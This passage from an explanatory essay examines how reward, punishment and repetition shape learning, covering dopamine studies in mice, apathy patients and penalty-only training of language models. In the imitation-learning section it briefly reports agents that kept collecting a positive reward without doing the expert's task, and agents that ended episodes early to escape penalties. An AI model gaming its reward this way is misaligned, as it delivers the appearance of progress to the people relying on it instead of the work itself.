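| 1, water | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.1 |
| 2, no water | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0.09 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.19 |

The missing water lowers the value of going left, but the link between the tone and the left turn still grows stronger because the mouse turned left again. This is value-free learning, which strengthens an association or habit without using an estimate of reward. Thorndike once proposed a similar idea, the law of exercise, in which repetition alone strengthens a connection, but he later abandoned it.

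The recordings fit this rule. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. The response shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar tone with white noise, the same turn produced a larger response, as expected if the brain had not yet linked that turn to the noise.

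Dopamine in the tail of the striatum did not change significantly when the researchers gave three times the usual amount of water on some trials and none on others. In the same tests, dopamine in the lower front part of the striatum changed as a reward prediction error should, so the tests could detect such a response.

To test whether the signal matters for learning, Greenstreet and colleagues destroyed the tail of the striatum in 11 mice before training. These mice learned more slowly than 10 control mice and never did as well. Removing only the dopamine neurons that reach the tail had similar effects but did not slow the mice's movement between ports.

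The researchers also used light to release extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum just as mice were about to respond to one of the sounds. Over the session, the mice increasingly chose the side that went with that sound. They were no more likely to choose it on the stimulated trials, so the dopamine was changing later choices instead of triggering movement. The mice did not seek out or avoid places where they received the stimulation, which suggests that it was neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

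Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats, such as air puffs, and have proposed that it signals errors in predicting danger. Greenstreet's team saw threat responses in the same mice. Different groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals, but this still needs testing.

### Why repetition is not enough

Action prediction errors and reward signals both affect what an animal does later, but only a reward signal lets the animal favour actions that lead to better results. An action prediction error strengthens whatever the animal does, so an animal that makes a mistake often enough will learn to repeat it.

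Greenstreet and colleagues found in simulation that a value-free learner, which strengthens actions through repetition, could not learn the task alone. It began by going left and right equally often, so it strengthened both choices equally and continued to choose at random. A learner that used reward could solve the task, and combining the two produced faster learning than reward alone. Once reward has made a mouse go left on 80% of high-tone trials, for example, repetition strengthens the correct turn four times as often as the wrong one.

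The mice behaved much like the combined model. Silencing output neurons in the tail had little effect early in training, but began to affect choices consistently once the mice were correct on more than about 65% of trials. In expert mice, shutting down the tail worsened performance, while shutting down the inner part of the upper striatum did not. Reward seems to select the action first, and repetition then turns it into a habit. This would explain why an animal may continue a habit after it no longer wants the food the habit brought.

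### What set the animals moving?

An animal can therefore learn patterns and strengthen habits without a reward for each one. This is evidence against the strongest form of the learning claim, that reward shapes everything an animal learns, but it does not show that an animal can start or direct an action without reward.

The mice that got no water in the virtual corridors still ran, but mice often run on wheels in their cages, and running may be rewarding in itself. That could explain why they ran, but not how they learned to tell leaves from circles, since they ran in both corridors. Costa's rats learned without any food that A led to B, but they used this knowledge to search for food, and only after B had come to predict it. Greenstreet's mice were thirsty and had worked for water from the start.

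Removing dopamine from the tail of the striatum did not slow the mice's movements between ports or make them wait longer between trials, so the mice did not need that signal to act. But their other dopamine pathways were intact, including the ones that responded to water. None of these experiments tested whether an animal would still run, search or choose if its whole reward system stopped working.

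## Is punishment just negative reward?

Animals also act to prevent harm, which experiments with food and water leave out. Reinforcement learning usually represents harm as a reward below zero, so a drop of water might count as +1 and an electric shock as −1. This is convenient, but the minus sign may not mean anything.

### Where to put zero

Suppose a task never ends, and someone adds the same number c to every reward. The agent gets an extra c now, an extra γc counting from the next step, and so on:

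c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

*Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) derives that, in a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward changes the best achievable value of every action by c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and c = −20, every value falls by 200. If going left was worth 30 and going right 25, they are now worth −170 and −175, so left is still better by 5. An agent that used to get only positive rewards may now get only penalties, but its best policy is the same. The zero that separates reward from punishment is therefore arbitrary in such a task.

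The constant can still affect an agent that is learning. Suppose it starts by valuing every action at 0 and always picks the action with the highest estimate. If all rewards are positive, the first action it tries looks better than the rest, and it may never try another. If they are all negative, each action it tries looks worse than the untried ones, so it tries them all.

In a task that can end, the constant can change the best policy too. Suppose an agent gets 5 points for walking out of a room, which takes at least three steps, and γ is 0.9. These are its discounted totals:

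| Added reward per step | Leaves on step 3 | Leaves on step 10 | Never leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.34 | −4.58 | −10 |
| 0 | 4.05 | 1.94 | 0 |
| +1 | 6.76 | 8.45 | 10 |

A penalty of 1 point per step makes the agent hurry to the exit, while a bonus of 1 point per step makes it stay and never collect the 5 points. Any bonus above about 0.56 has the same effect. The agent now controls how many times it receives the constant. Nothing comes after the exit, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 per step, so the agent can now choose 0 per step by leaving.

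Engineers have seen both effects in imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's recorded behaviour. In one method, a second network estimates the probability D that each action came from the expert, and a formula turns D into a reward. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, and the reward log D is never positive. At D = 0.5 they are +0.69 and −0.69. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes agents that kept collecting the positive reward without attempting the expert's task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes agents that ended the episode as soon as they could to avoid more negative reward. When an episode could end in several ways, agents trained with the negative formula failed to learn the task.

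### What reinforces avoidance?

*Avoiding Punishment Is Its Own Reward* (Gross, 2006) gives the example of a monkey that learns to press a button to avoid a bitter drink. The monkey may keep pressing long after it last tasted the drink. If consequences strengthen actions, it is hard to see what strengthens this one, because nothing happens when the monkey presses the button.

In the 1940s the psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer proposed an answer, now called two-factor theory. Suppose a dog hears a tone before each shock and can prevent the shock by jumping a barrier. First, classical conditioning makes the dog afraid of the tone. Then the dog finds that jumping turns off the tone, its fear subsides, and the relief reinforces the jump. On this account, avoidance is ordinary negative reinforcement because the jump removes fear. *Pain, decisions, and actions*, a review of pain research, presents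 a version of this theory by Mowrer and Lamoreaux.

The theory predicts that avoidance weakens as fear fades. In 1963 Leon Kamin and two colleagues found that rats were less afraid of a warning signal after avoiding 27 shocks in a row than after avoiding nine, but they still avoided the shocks. In 1966 Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline removed the warning signal. Shocks came at random, and pressing a lever only made them less frequent for a while, but most rats learned to press it. A defender of Mowrer could say that the rats feared something else, such as the passing of time since their last press. But without independent evidence of that fear, the explanation has the same circularity that Meehl was trying to remove from the law of effect.

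Another possibility is that safety is itself a reward. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, cite a 1975 experiment in which a signal followed each successful avoidance response. The signal later worked as a positive reinforcer in its own right, the kind of independent evidence Meehl wanted.

Prediction errors explain how an absence could have this effect. Suppose the shock is worth −1 and the tone has come to be worth −0.8. The dog jumps, the tone stops, and the dog is in a safe place worth 0. The error is

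δ = 0 + γ × 0 − (−0.8) = +0.8

The result is better than the dog expected, even though nothing good has happened, so its tendency to jump grows stronger. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, a review, proposes that dopamine signals this difference between the expected and actual result, and that how pleasant the relief feels can roughly measure it.

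As the dog keeps avoiding shocks, the tone's value rises towards 0 and the error shrinks. The dog can still keep jumping if it learns a separate value for each action. Jumping might have a value of −0.05, because it takes effort, and waiting a value of −0.8. If the experimenter secretly disconnects the shock, the value of waiting stays at −0.8 because the dog never waits. By contrast, when a rat presses a lever for food and the food stops, each unrewarded press lowers the value of pressing. The action-value account therefore explains why avoidance can outlast both the danger and the fear, without needing a new reward for every jump.

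It also suggests why avoidance can do harm. Someone who never bends a sore back cannot find out that bending has become safe. *Pain, decisions, and actions* reports that excessive avoidance worsens chronic pain and strongly predicts how disabled a patient becomes.

### Is avoiding a loss like winning?

Kim and colleagues tested the idea that safety is a reward by scanning 16 people's brains while they played for money. On some trials, one choice had a 60% chance of winning $1 and the other had a 30% chance. On other trials, one choice had a 60% chance of avoiding a $1 loss and the other had a 30% chance. In both kinds of trial, the better choice was worth 30 cents more on average. Subtracting $1 from every outcome turns the winning trials into the losing ones, so the experiment also tests whether zero is arbitrary for people.

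The medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, became more active when people won money or avoided losing it, and less active when they lost money or missed a win. Its response to outcomes was therefore similar for an avoided loss and a gain.

When people could win, they also chose faster (in about 0.82 seconds, compared with 0.97 when they could lose) and preferred the better choice more clearly. Prediction errors for winning appeared in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Errors for losing appeared in other areas, including the insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain. Kim and colleagues found no area that treated an avoided loss as a positive reward prediction error. With only 16 people in the study, this is weak evidence that no such area exists, but a direct comparison of the two games also showed a stronger error signal in the ventral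 striatum during the winning game.

Money may make avoidance look too much like reward, since keeping a dollar and gaining one are easy to compare. In *The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing*, Claes, Laing and colleagues (2026) used a burst of loud noise instead and scanned 82 people. Participants first saw two shapes on a screen, each followed by the noise. They then got a switch, with a limited number of presses, that cancelled the noise after one shape but not the other.

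Successful avoidance produced more activity than unsuccessful avoidance in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that overlaps with the one in Kim's study. It also produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens than learning that a different stimulus was safe. Areas involved in threat and learning, including the insula and the substantia nigra, which contains dopamine neurons, were more active early in avoidance learning than later. These results fit the idea that people first learn from unexpected safety and then come to value it. But the noise played only on unsuccessful trials, so hearing it could explain part of the difference between successful and unsuccessful avoidance. Scans also can't show that activity in any of these areas strengthened the button press.

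### Brain circuits for harm

If the brain used one scale for reward and punishment, harm should push the same signal in the opposite direction from reward, and much of the evidence fits this. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, reviews recordings in which shocks, painful pinches and air puffs briefly reduced the firing of most dopamine neurons. These neurons already fire slowly, but Schultz argues that a pause can still be a strong signal, just as a light in a dim hall is more noticeable when it goes out than when it becomes three times brighter. The length of a pause can also vary with the size of the disappointment.

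Part of this signal comes from the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain. In 2007 Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka found that, in monkeys, its neurons became more active after a cue that meant no reward and less active after a cue that meant reward. Stimulating the habenula made dopamine neurons fire less. In a later experiment, many habenula neurons responded most to the worst event possible in each setting, a missing reward in one and an air puff in another. These neurons seem to respond to how bad an outcome is compared with the alternatives, as an agent does in an endless task.

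Two groups of neurons in the striatum could turn bursts and pauses in dopamine activity into different behaviour. Neurons of the direct pathway carry D1 dopamine receptors and tend to promote action, while those of the indirect pathway carry D2 receptors and tend to suppress it. In 2012 Alexxai Kravitz and colleagues gave mice two triggers to touch, one of which switched on a laser that activated one group of neurons. Mice came to prefer the laser trigger when it activated direct-pathway neurons and to avoid it when it activated indirect-pathway neurons, though the avoidance did not last. The division is less clear during normal movement, when both pathways become active together.

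Some dopamine neurons fire more in response to harm, which a single signal for reward and punishment would not predict. Schultz puts the share at 5 to 15% for events such as air puffs. Some studies found that 35 to 65% responded to cues that predicted such events, which is odd because the puff itself should matter more than its warning. In these studies, the warnings and the reward cues were both pictures. When experimenters changed the reward cue to a sound, the share of neurons excited by the warning picture fell from 65% to less than 15%. Most of the neurons had apparently responded to the warning picture before distinguishing it from the reward picture.

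Later work found a region where dopamine probably does respond to threat. In 2018 William Menegas and colleagues reported that dopamine in the tail of the striatum increased with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus, and did not track reward. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply this region still backed away from a new object at first, but did not learn to keep away from it. In a choice task, mice avoided the option that activated these neurons. Greenstreet's mice did not avoid stimulation of the same region, so the role of this dopamine is still uncertain. If Menegas is right, more dopamine can reinforce avoidance in one part of the striatum and approach in another.

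### Where one scale falls short

An animal that must cross a dangerous field to reach food has to weigh the danger against the food. A single scale, with punishment as negative reward, describes that choice well, but it is a less accurate description of how the animal learns and moves.

A single number for how bad a shock is doesn't predict which actions a rat will learn in order to avoid it. In 1970 the psychologist Robert Bolles pointed out that rats quickly learn to avoid a shock by jumping out of a box, but many fail to learn to press a lever to avoid it. The same rats readily press levers for food. Bolles argued that a frightened animal mostly freezes, flees or fights, so it learns best when one of those responses works.

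People show a milder version of this. They find it easier to learn to act for a reward than to hold still for one, and easier to hold still to avoid a punishment than to act. If reward and punishment were on a single scale, only the difference in outcome should matter. *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning during Pain Avoidance* links the strength of this bias to activity in different brain areas when people avoid pain and when they seek reward. This correlation fits the differences Kim and colleagues found, but it doesn't prove that avoiding pain and seeking reward use separate mechanisms.

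A reward of −1 can reasonably represent how much an animal would give up to avoid a shock, but it leaves out which responses the shock makes likely and which parts of the brain learn from it.

### Training by penalty alone

Machines have no such built-in responses to harm, so they offer a cleaner test of whether punishment works like reward with the sign reversed. When engineers subtract a baseline from the reward in policy-gradient training, even a positive reward can act as a punishment. If the baseline is a running average of 4, an action that earns 3 counts as −1 and becomes less likely.

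GRPO, a common method for training language models, compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a model gives six right answers, scored 1, and two wrong ones, scored 0, each right answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Scoring them 0 and −1 instead gives the same numbers, so to train a model by penalty alone, researchers have to leave the right answers out of the update.

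Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 7,500 mathematics problems. They call making wrong answers less likely "negative reinforcement", but psychologists would call it punishment. They measured how often the model solved a test problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts was right.

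| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewards and penalties (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% |

Penalties alone did almost as well as the full method on a single attempt, and kept the variety that helps over many attempts. Zhu and colleagues explain this by how a penalty changes the model's scores for the next piece of text. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer "6" a probability of 0.5, the right answer "4" a probability of 0.4, and "9" a probability of 0.1. Penalising "6" changes their underlying scores in proportion to −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05. The right answer gains most because the model already gave it a higher probability than "9". If that probability had been 0.001, the figure for the right answer would have been only +0.0005.

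Penalties should therefore help little on problems the model can hardly solve, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found this. The scores below are percentages.

| Model and test | Before | Penalties only | Rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logic puzzles | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

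The Qwen model may have seen some of the mathematics test before. Given the first 60% of a question, it reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time. But penalties also raised Llama's score from 60.4 to 67.2 on a different set of puzzles. Llama could already often solve these puzzles and showed no sign of having memorised them, so memorisation can't fully explain the gains from penalties.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had less success with penalties alone in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Across three models, training on only right or only wrong answers worked less well than training on both. One model trained only on penalties made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, because each penalty moved probability away from likely words without indicating a good replacement. Zhu and colleagues had also seen performance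 decline after hundreds of updates.

Penalties are most useful when failures are easier to verify than successes. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, found that about a fifth of the programs that passed the available tests in one benchmark were incorrect, so rewarding every pass would have reinforced mistakes. They penalised only failures, and reduced each penalty once the model had become less likely to give that answer than it was before training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved an average of 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts across five benchmarks, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training.

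On a single attempt at the same programming benchmark, however, GRPO scored 37.2% against 26.9%. Xu and colleagues also scaled each penalty by the share of the model's 16 answers that passed, and ignored questions on which every answer failed. Penalties worked less well without this scaling. Their method never directly rewards an answer for passing, but the model can learn from its failures on a question only if some of its other answers pass.

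## What happens to action when the brain's reward system fails?

According to the activation claim, an animal needs a working reward system to act at all. A trained program, by contrast, keeps acting after an engineer deletes its reward code. Researchers cannot remove an animal's whole reward system, but they can breed mice that make no dopamine, the chemical messenger that carries much of the brain's teaching signal.

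### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Geneticists produced dopamine-deficient mice in the 1990s by disabling an enzyme that dopamine neurons need to make dopamine, while keeping it in the neurons that make noradrenaline, a related messenger. The pups seem normal at birth, but they become almost inactive, stop feeding and starve to death before they are a month old, even with appetising food in the cage. An injection of L-dopa, which the neurons can convert into dopamine without the missing enzyme, lets the mice move and eat for a few hours, and with daily injections they grow up.

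A mouse might ignore food because it has not learned where the food is, because it no longer enjoys eating, or because nothing drives it to get the food. Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, tried to separate these explanations using a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. They gave caffeine to some mice that had no dopamine, which got them moving and eating. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006), in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, report that the mice on caffeine chose arms at random but ate all the food whenever they chose the right one. The researchers then gave the same mice L-dopa, and on the first day the mice mostly chose the arm with the food, so they must have learned its location earlier, while they had no dopamine.

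*Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a comment on the study, concludes that mice need dopamine to want rewards, but not to learn about them or like them. The evidence about liking is the weakest, since a mouse can eat food without enjoying it. *Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice* (Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter, 2005) gives some support to the claim about learning, because mice without dopamine came to prefer a compartment where they had received morphine.

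A later experiment by Robinson's group gave a different result. Ten mice first learned, on L-dopa, that pressing either of two levers brought food. For the next 12 days, only the lever under a blinking light worked, and pressing the other one switched off both levers for 20 seconds. Five mice were on L-dopa during these sessions and came to prefer the working lever. The five on caffeine did not, although they ate every pellet they earned. When all ten then received L-dopa, the caffeine group did not prefer the working lever on the first day, whereas the maze mice had preferred the right arm from the first day. The caffeine group improved over several days, somewhat faster than the L-dopa group had at first.

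Perhaps dopamine is necessary for learning about levers but not places. But Robinson and colleagues noticed that mice on L-dopa went to the food tray within about five seconds of a successful press, while mice on caffeine wandered around the chamber and found the pellet later. A long gap between press and pellet makes the connection harder to learn, so weak motivation could have caused the poor learning. The experiment had five mice in each group, too few to settle which explanation is right.

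The researchers then used a virus to restore dopamine production in the neurons that reach the upper striatum. This was enough for the mice to learn which lever worked and to press it as much as normal mice did, even when six pellets required 300 presses.

### Did the mice just never learn to look for food?

Wise and Jordan (2021), in *Dopamine, behavior, and addiction*, explain the starvation as a failure of learning. On their account, a young mouse has to learn to approach food, and without dopamine it never learns. It keeps only its reflexes, so it swallows food placed in its mouth and escapes from unpleasant things, but it does not search for food.

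The maze result is evidence against the strongest version of this view, in which animals learn nothing about rewards without dopamine. It is weaker evidence about pups, because the maze mice had grown up on daily L-dopa and had already learned to find food. However, those same adults stop eating again when their L-dopa wears off, in a cage where they have eaten many times. This is a problem for Wise and Jordan's explanation, because the mice must already have learned that food is there.

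Wise and Jordan describe another case of knowledge without action. Animals that had learned to press a lever for cocaine stopped after researchers destroyed their dopamine neurons. They still pressed for apomorphine, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors, so they remembered the lever and could press it. This supports the activation claim for learned actions that bring reward.

### Wanting and liking

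In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. If so, animals without dopamine might ignore food because it no longer tastes good. Kent Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. The test works even on a rat that will not fetch anything for itself, because an experimenter can run a sweet solution into its mouth and record its expression.

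Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe what happened when rats lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in their striatum. (This is Terry Robinson, not Siobhan Robinson, who led the mouse experiments.) The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they licked at a sweet solution just as normal rats do. They could also learn to dislike it, and after training that made the taste unpleasant, they gaped and shook their heads. Conversely, stimulating dopamine systems made rats pursue and eat more food without making them lick at it more.

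Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for wanting a reward and not for liking it. They call this kind of wanting incentive salience, the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, has on an animal. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks when he means these underlying processes, which can occur without conscious desire or pleasure. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said both buttons gave them nothing, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

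The quotation marks are also a reminder that the facial test does not prove that a rat feels pleasure. It shows only that the rat reacts to sweetness, by licking its lips, as animals that enjoy it do. People can report what they feel, and the evidence from them agrees with the results in rats. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about them. In other studies, drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much people wanted rewards but not how much they liked them.

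In 1993 the two researchers built a theory of addiction on this distinction. They proposed that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system overreact to drugs and their cues, so that some people want a drug more and more without liking it any better. Thirty years later, they judge that specialists in emotion have mostly given up the idea that dopamine causes pleasure, although some prominent addiction researchers still write as if it did. They are assessing their own theory, but Wise and Jordan, who disagree with them about learning, also report that animals without dopamine still respond to rewards but stop responding to the cues that predict them.

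Pleasure is therefore not enough to make an animal act. Berridge's rats could still "like" sugar, so part of their reward system was working, but they would have starved even with sugar next to them.

### Activity without detectable dopamine

Mice without dopamine are not always as still as those rats. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* (2017), Fujita, Hagino and colleagues watched six of them in their home cages at night. A day after the last L-dopa injection, when dopamine released in the striatum is below 2% of normal, they moved about as much as ordinary mice. After three days, when dopamine is no longer detectable, they moved less but still became active once the lights went out. They also went to their food about as often as ordinary mice and spent about as long there.

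These mice did not eat as much of it, though. The researchers had to give them a soft gel because they have trouble with hard pellets, and the researchers suggest that a lack of dopamine may also make swallowing difficult. Some of the starvation that looks like a loss of motivation could therefore come from difficulty eating.

The rats lost their dopamine as adults, while the mice had been short of it since birth, so the mice's brains had time to compensate. For example, *Reduced Cortical Pyramidal Neuron Membrane Excitability and Synaptic Function in Parkinsonian Mice* (2026) notes that the dopamine receptors of these mice become unusually sensitive. To check whether traces of dopamine were keeping the mice active, Fujita's group gave them haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Ordinary mice on the drug ate nothing during the first three hours of darkness, but it did not significantly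 reduce eating in the dopamine-deficient mice. The dopamine-deficient mice seem to rely partly on some other mechanism, although their altered receptors may also respond differently to the drug.

These results strongly suggest that some brains can start an action without dopamine. A brain that developed with a normal supply seems to depend on it much more, so evidence from people who lose part of the reward system as adults is especially useful.

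### A man who couldn't be bothered

The striatum belongs to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that send out much of their output through the globus pallidus. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) is a study of KD, a 41-year-old man, after strokes had damaged the inner part of the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain.

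KD recovered physically within days, but he went from outgoing to withdrawn. He lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He answered questions briefly and asked none. His intelligence was normal and he was not depressed. Three neurologists examined him four times and found no weakness, slowness or loss of coordination.

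The researchers gave KD two tests that required only eye movements. In one, he watched a light turn from red to amber to green, then had to look at a target as soon as possible after the green. The payment in pence was

R = 150 × e^(−t/100)

where t is the time since the green light, in thousandths of a second. People take about 200 thousandths of a second to prepare an eye movement. Someone who waits for green and moves after 280 earns about 9p, while someone who guesses when green will come and moves after 63 earns about 80p. Moving too soon costs 10p. Healthy volunteers gambled more as the session went on, and 42% of their eye movements were early enough to count as guesses. For KD the figure was 8%, and it did not rise with practice.

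In the other test, a target appeared on the left or the right, and only one side paid. The paying side changed every 10 to 14 trials. Healthy volunteers moved their eyes slightly faster towards the side that paid, but KD moved his equally fast towards both. The researchers then gave him levodopa, and later ropinirole, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors directly. The times below are in thousandths of a second.

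| | Time to paying side | Time to other side | Early movements in the traffic-light test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 206 | 219 | 42% |
| KD before treatment | 235 | 236 | 8% |
| KD an hour after his first levodopa | 211 | 238 | 14%, rising to 43% |
| KD on ropinirole | 183 | 208 | 45% |

Practice might explain some of the improvement, but it can't easily explain why levodopa sped KD up only towards the rewarded side. When he stopped taking levodopa for four weeks, the difference between the two sides was no longer significant and he made fewer early movements. If dopamine had only taught him to respond to reward, these effects should have lasted longer. He seems to have needed the drug at the time of acting, as the activation claim predicts.

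On ropinirole he also talked more freely, took an interest in what was going on around him and found a job. His score on an apathy scale fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, within the normal range. KD was a single patient who knew he was taking a drug, so expectation may have contributed to these changes. It is less likely to explain differences of a few hundredths of a second in his eye movements.

### A man who waited to be prompted

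KD's apathy was mild compared with some cases. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens, 2020) describes a range from apathy to akinetic mutism, in which people are awake but hardly move or speak. Some patients have what the neurologist Dominique Laplane called loss of psychic self-activation. When left alone, they do almost nothing and report that their minds are empty, but they may act when someone prompts them.

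*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) reports three years of follow-up on a patient of this kind, LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. After a 15-day coma, he did not speak or start any activity unless someone stimulated him. His voice was faint, but he could raise it for a while if asked. He said he had no feelings, but might have some if something exceptionally intense happened.

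Scans showed damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, mostly in the upper parts. The lower striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, was largely intact. Doctors gradually raised his levodopa to 750 milligrams a day, saw no visible effect, and stopped it. Even so, by the third year he was choosing films to watch and going shopping, and he had begun to dream again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about three quarters since the fifteenth month.

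LD's memory and planning did not recover with his drive. In a word-learning test where healthy people recall about 39 items unaided, he recalled 15 at fifteen months and 13 at three years. Riveros and colleagues infer that separate circuits support motivation and thinking, and that the lower circuit, which supports motivation, recovered because the injury had not destroyed it. The pattern of damage fits this explanation, but the injury was widespread and the researchers had no scans of his dopamine system. Other patients with the same syndrome have often failed to improve.

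### Is it really a failure of reward?

Another of several possible explanations for such patients' inactivity is that they find it hard to move. This may partly explain LD's inactivity, since he developed stiff postures and had trouble starting to walk, and his movement improved along with his drive. But difficulty in moving would not explain an empty mind or a lack of dreams, and KD moved normally.

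Another possibility is that effort has come to seem too great. If a meal is worth 5 to someone and the effort of cooking it counts for 2 against that, they will cook. They will stop if the meal's worth falls to 1 or the effort rises to 6, so inactivity alone can't distinguish a loss of reward from a rise in effort. KD's second test helps a little, because looking left and looking right take the same effort. If every movement had come to seem harder, he should have been slower on both sides, but the difference between them should have remained. Still, moving faster may itself take effort, and KD may no longer have thought a few pence worth it. Adam and colleagues accept that dopamine may have helped him overcome the effort of acting. They also considered whether he was afraid of the fines in the traffic-light test, but the other test had none.

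The damage may also have affected circuits with functions other than processing reward. KD's strokes damaged a major output of the basal ganglia, in the part most closely connected with frontal brain areas that assess value. A scan showed that the dopamine supply to his striatum was intact, so his reward signal may have been normal but unable to influence what he did. Palmisano and colleagues point out that noradrenaline, which keeps people alert, and serotonin also affect motivation.

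Starting an action could be a separate function from valuing its result. In *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, Batrancourt, Lecouturier and colleagues (2019) put 14 people with frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front of the brain, in a waiting room stocked with their favourite snacks and magazines. Over seven minutes they were mostly inactive, while healthy people looked around and then found something to do. The researchers suggest that the patients had trouble both getting started and judging what was worthwhile. Palmisano and colleagues describe people with brain injuries who talk about their plans and know what they want to do but can't begin. These cases are hard to reconcile with some philosophers' view that desires are states of the reward system. Similar inactivity may also have different causes, since a single small dose of levodopa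 changed KD's behaviour within an hour but LD didn't respond to the drug.

### Prompts, reflexes and emergencies

KD hardly did anything at home, but in the laboratory he completed 500 trials of the traffic-light test because someone asked him to. LD spoke louder when asked. People who have largely stopped starting things for themselves can therefore still act when prompted, and the damaged circuits seem more necessary for starting an action than for carrying it out.

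Prompted action may still need the reward system. Both men had only partial damage, and what remained may have been enough to carry out a request. Complying with a request can also bring a reward, such as a doctor's approval, and refusing can be unpleasant. None of these studies removed these social consequences.

Reflexes are a clearer exception to the activation claim. A mouse without dopamine swallows food in its mouth and escapes from harm, though many people would not count a reflex as the act of an agent. Sudden movement in Parkinson's disease is more interesting because it can be complex. Doctors have long used the term paradoxical kinesia for cases such as a patient who can barely walk but runs out of a burning building. These patients still know how to run, and an emergency can somehow trigger the movement when their own intention can't.

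People with Parkinson's disease keep some dopamine, so an emergency might get them moving by releasing what is left. Research on mice provides a partial check of this explanation. *Increase in excitability of hippocampal neurons during novelty-induced hyperlocomotion in dopamine-deficient mice* (Fujita, Ochiai and colleagues, 2020) describes mice that had almost no dopamine left three days after their last L-dopa, but became hyperactive when researchers put them somewhere new. A new place can therefore set off vigorous movement without a burst of dopamine, at least in an animal whose brain has had its whole life to adapt to the lack of dopamine.

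In each of these cases, something outside the agent triggers the action, such as a question, a fire or an unfamiliar cage. The evidence for the activation claim is strongest when the agent has to seek a reward without such a trigger. The mice that went to their food at night may be an exception, but darkness could have been their trigger. Fujita's group proposes testing them in constant light or constant darkness. If they still became active and went to their food on schedule, they would be starting actions on their own without detectable dopamine.

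## Is reward what people and animals are after, or only what teaches them?

KD did not start looking faster towards the side that paid until he took a dopamine drug. This suggests what he needed in order to act, but does not settle what he was trying to get. The oldest general answer to what people are after is psychological hedonism, the view that they ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. Hedonists accept that people want a warm meal or a friend's recovery, but think they want these only because they expect pleasure from them. This is the pursuit claim with "reward" taken to mean pleasure.

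### Butler's stone

In the 1720s the English clergyman Joseph Butler argued that pleasure cannot be all that people want. He pointed out that eating food is more enjoyable than swallowing a stone because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure of eating therefore depends on already wanting food. Similarly, a team's victory delights only those who wanted the team to win. Butler concluded that people want such things for their own sake, and that the pleasure comes from getting them.

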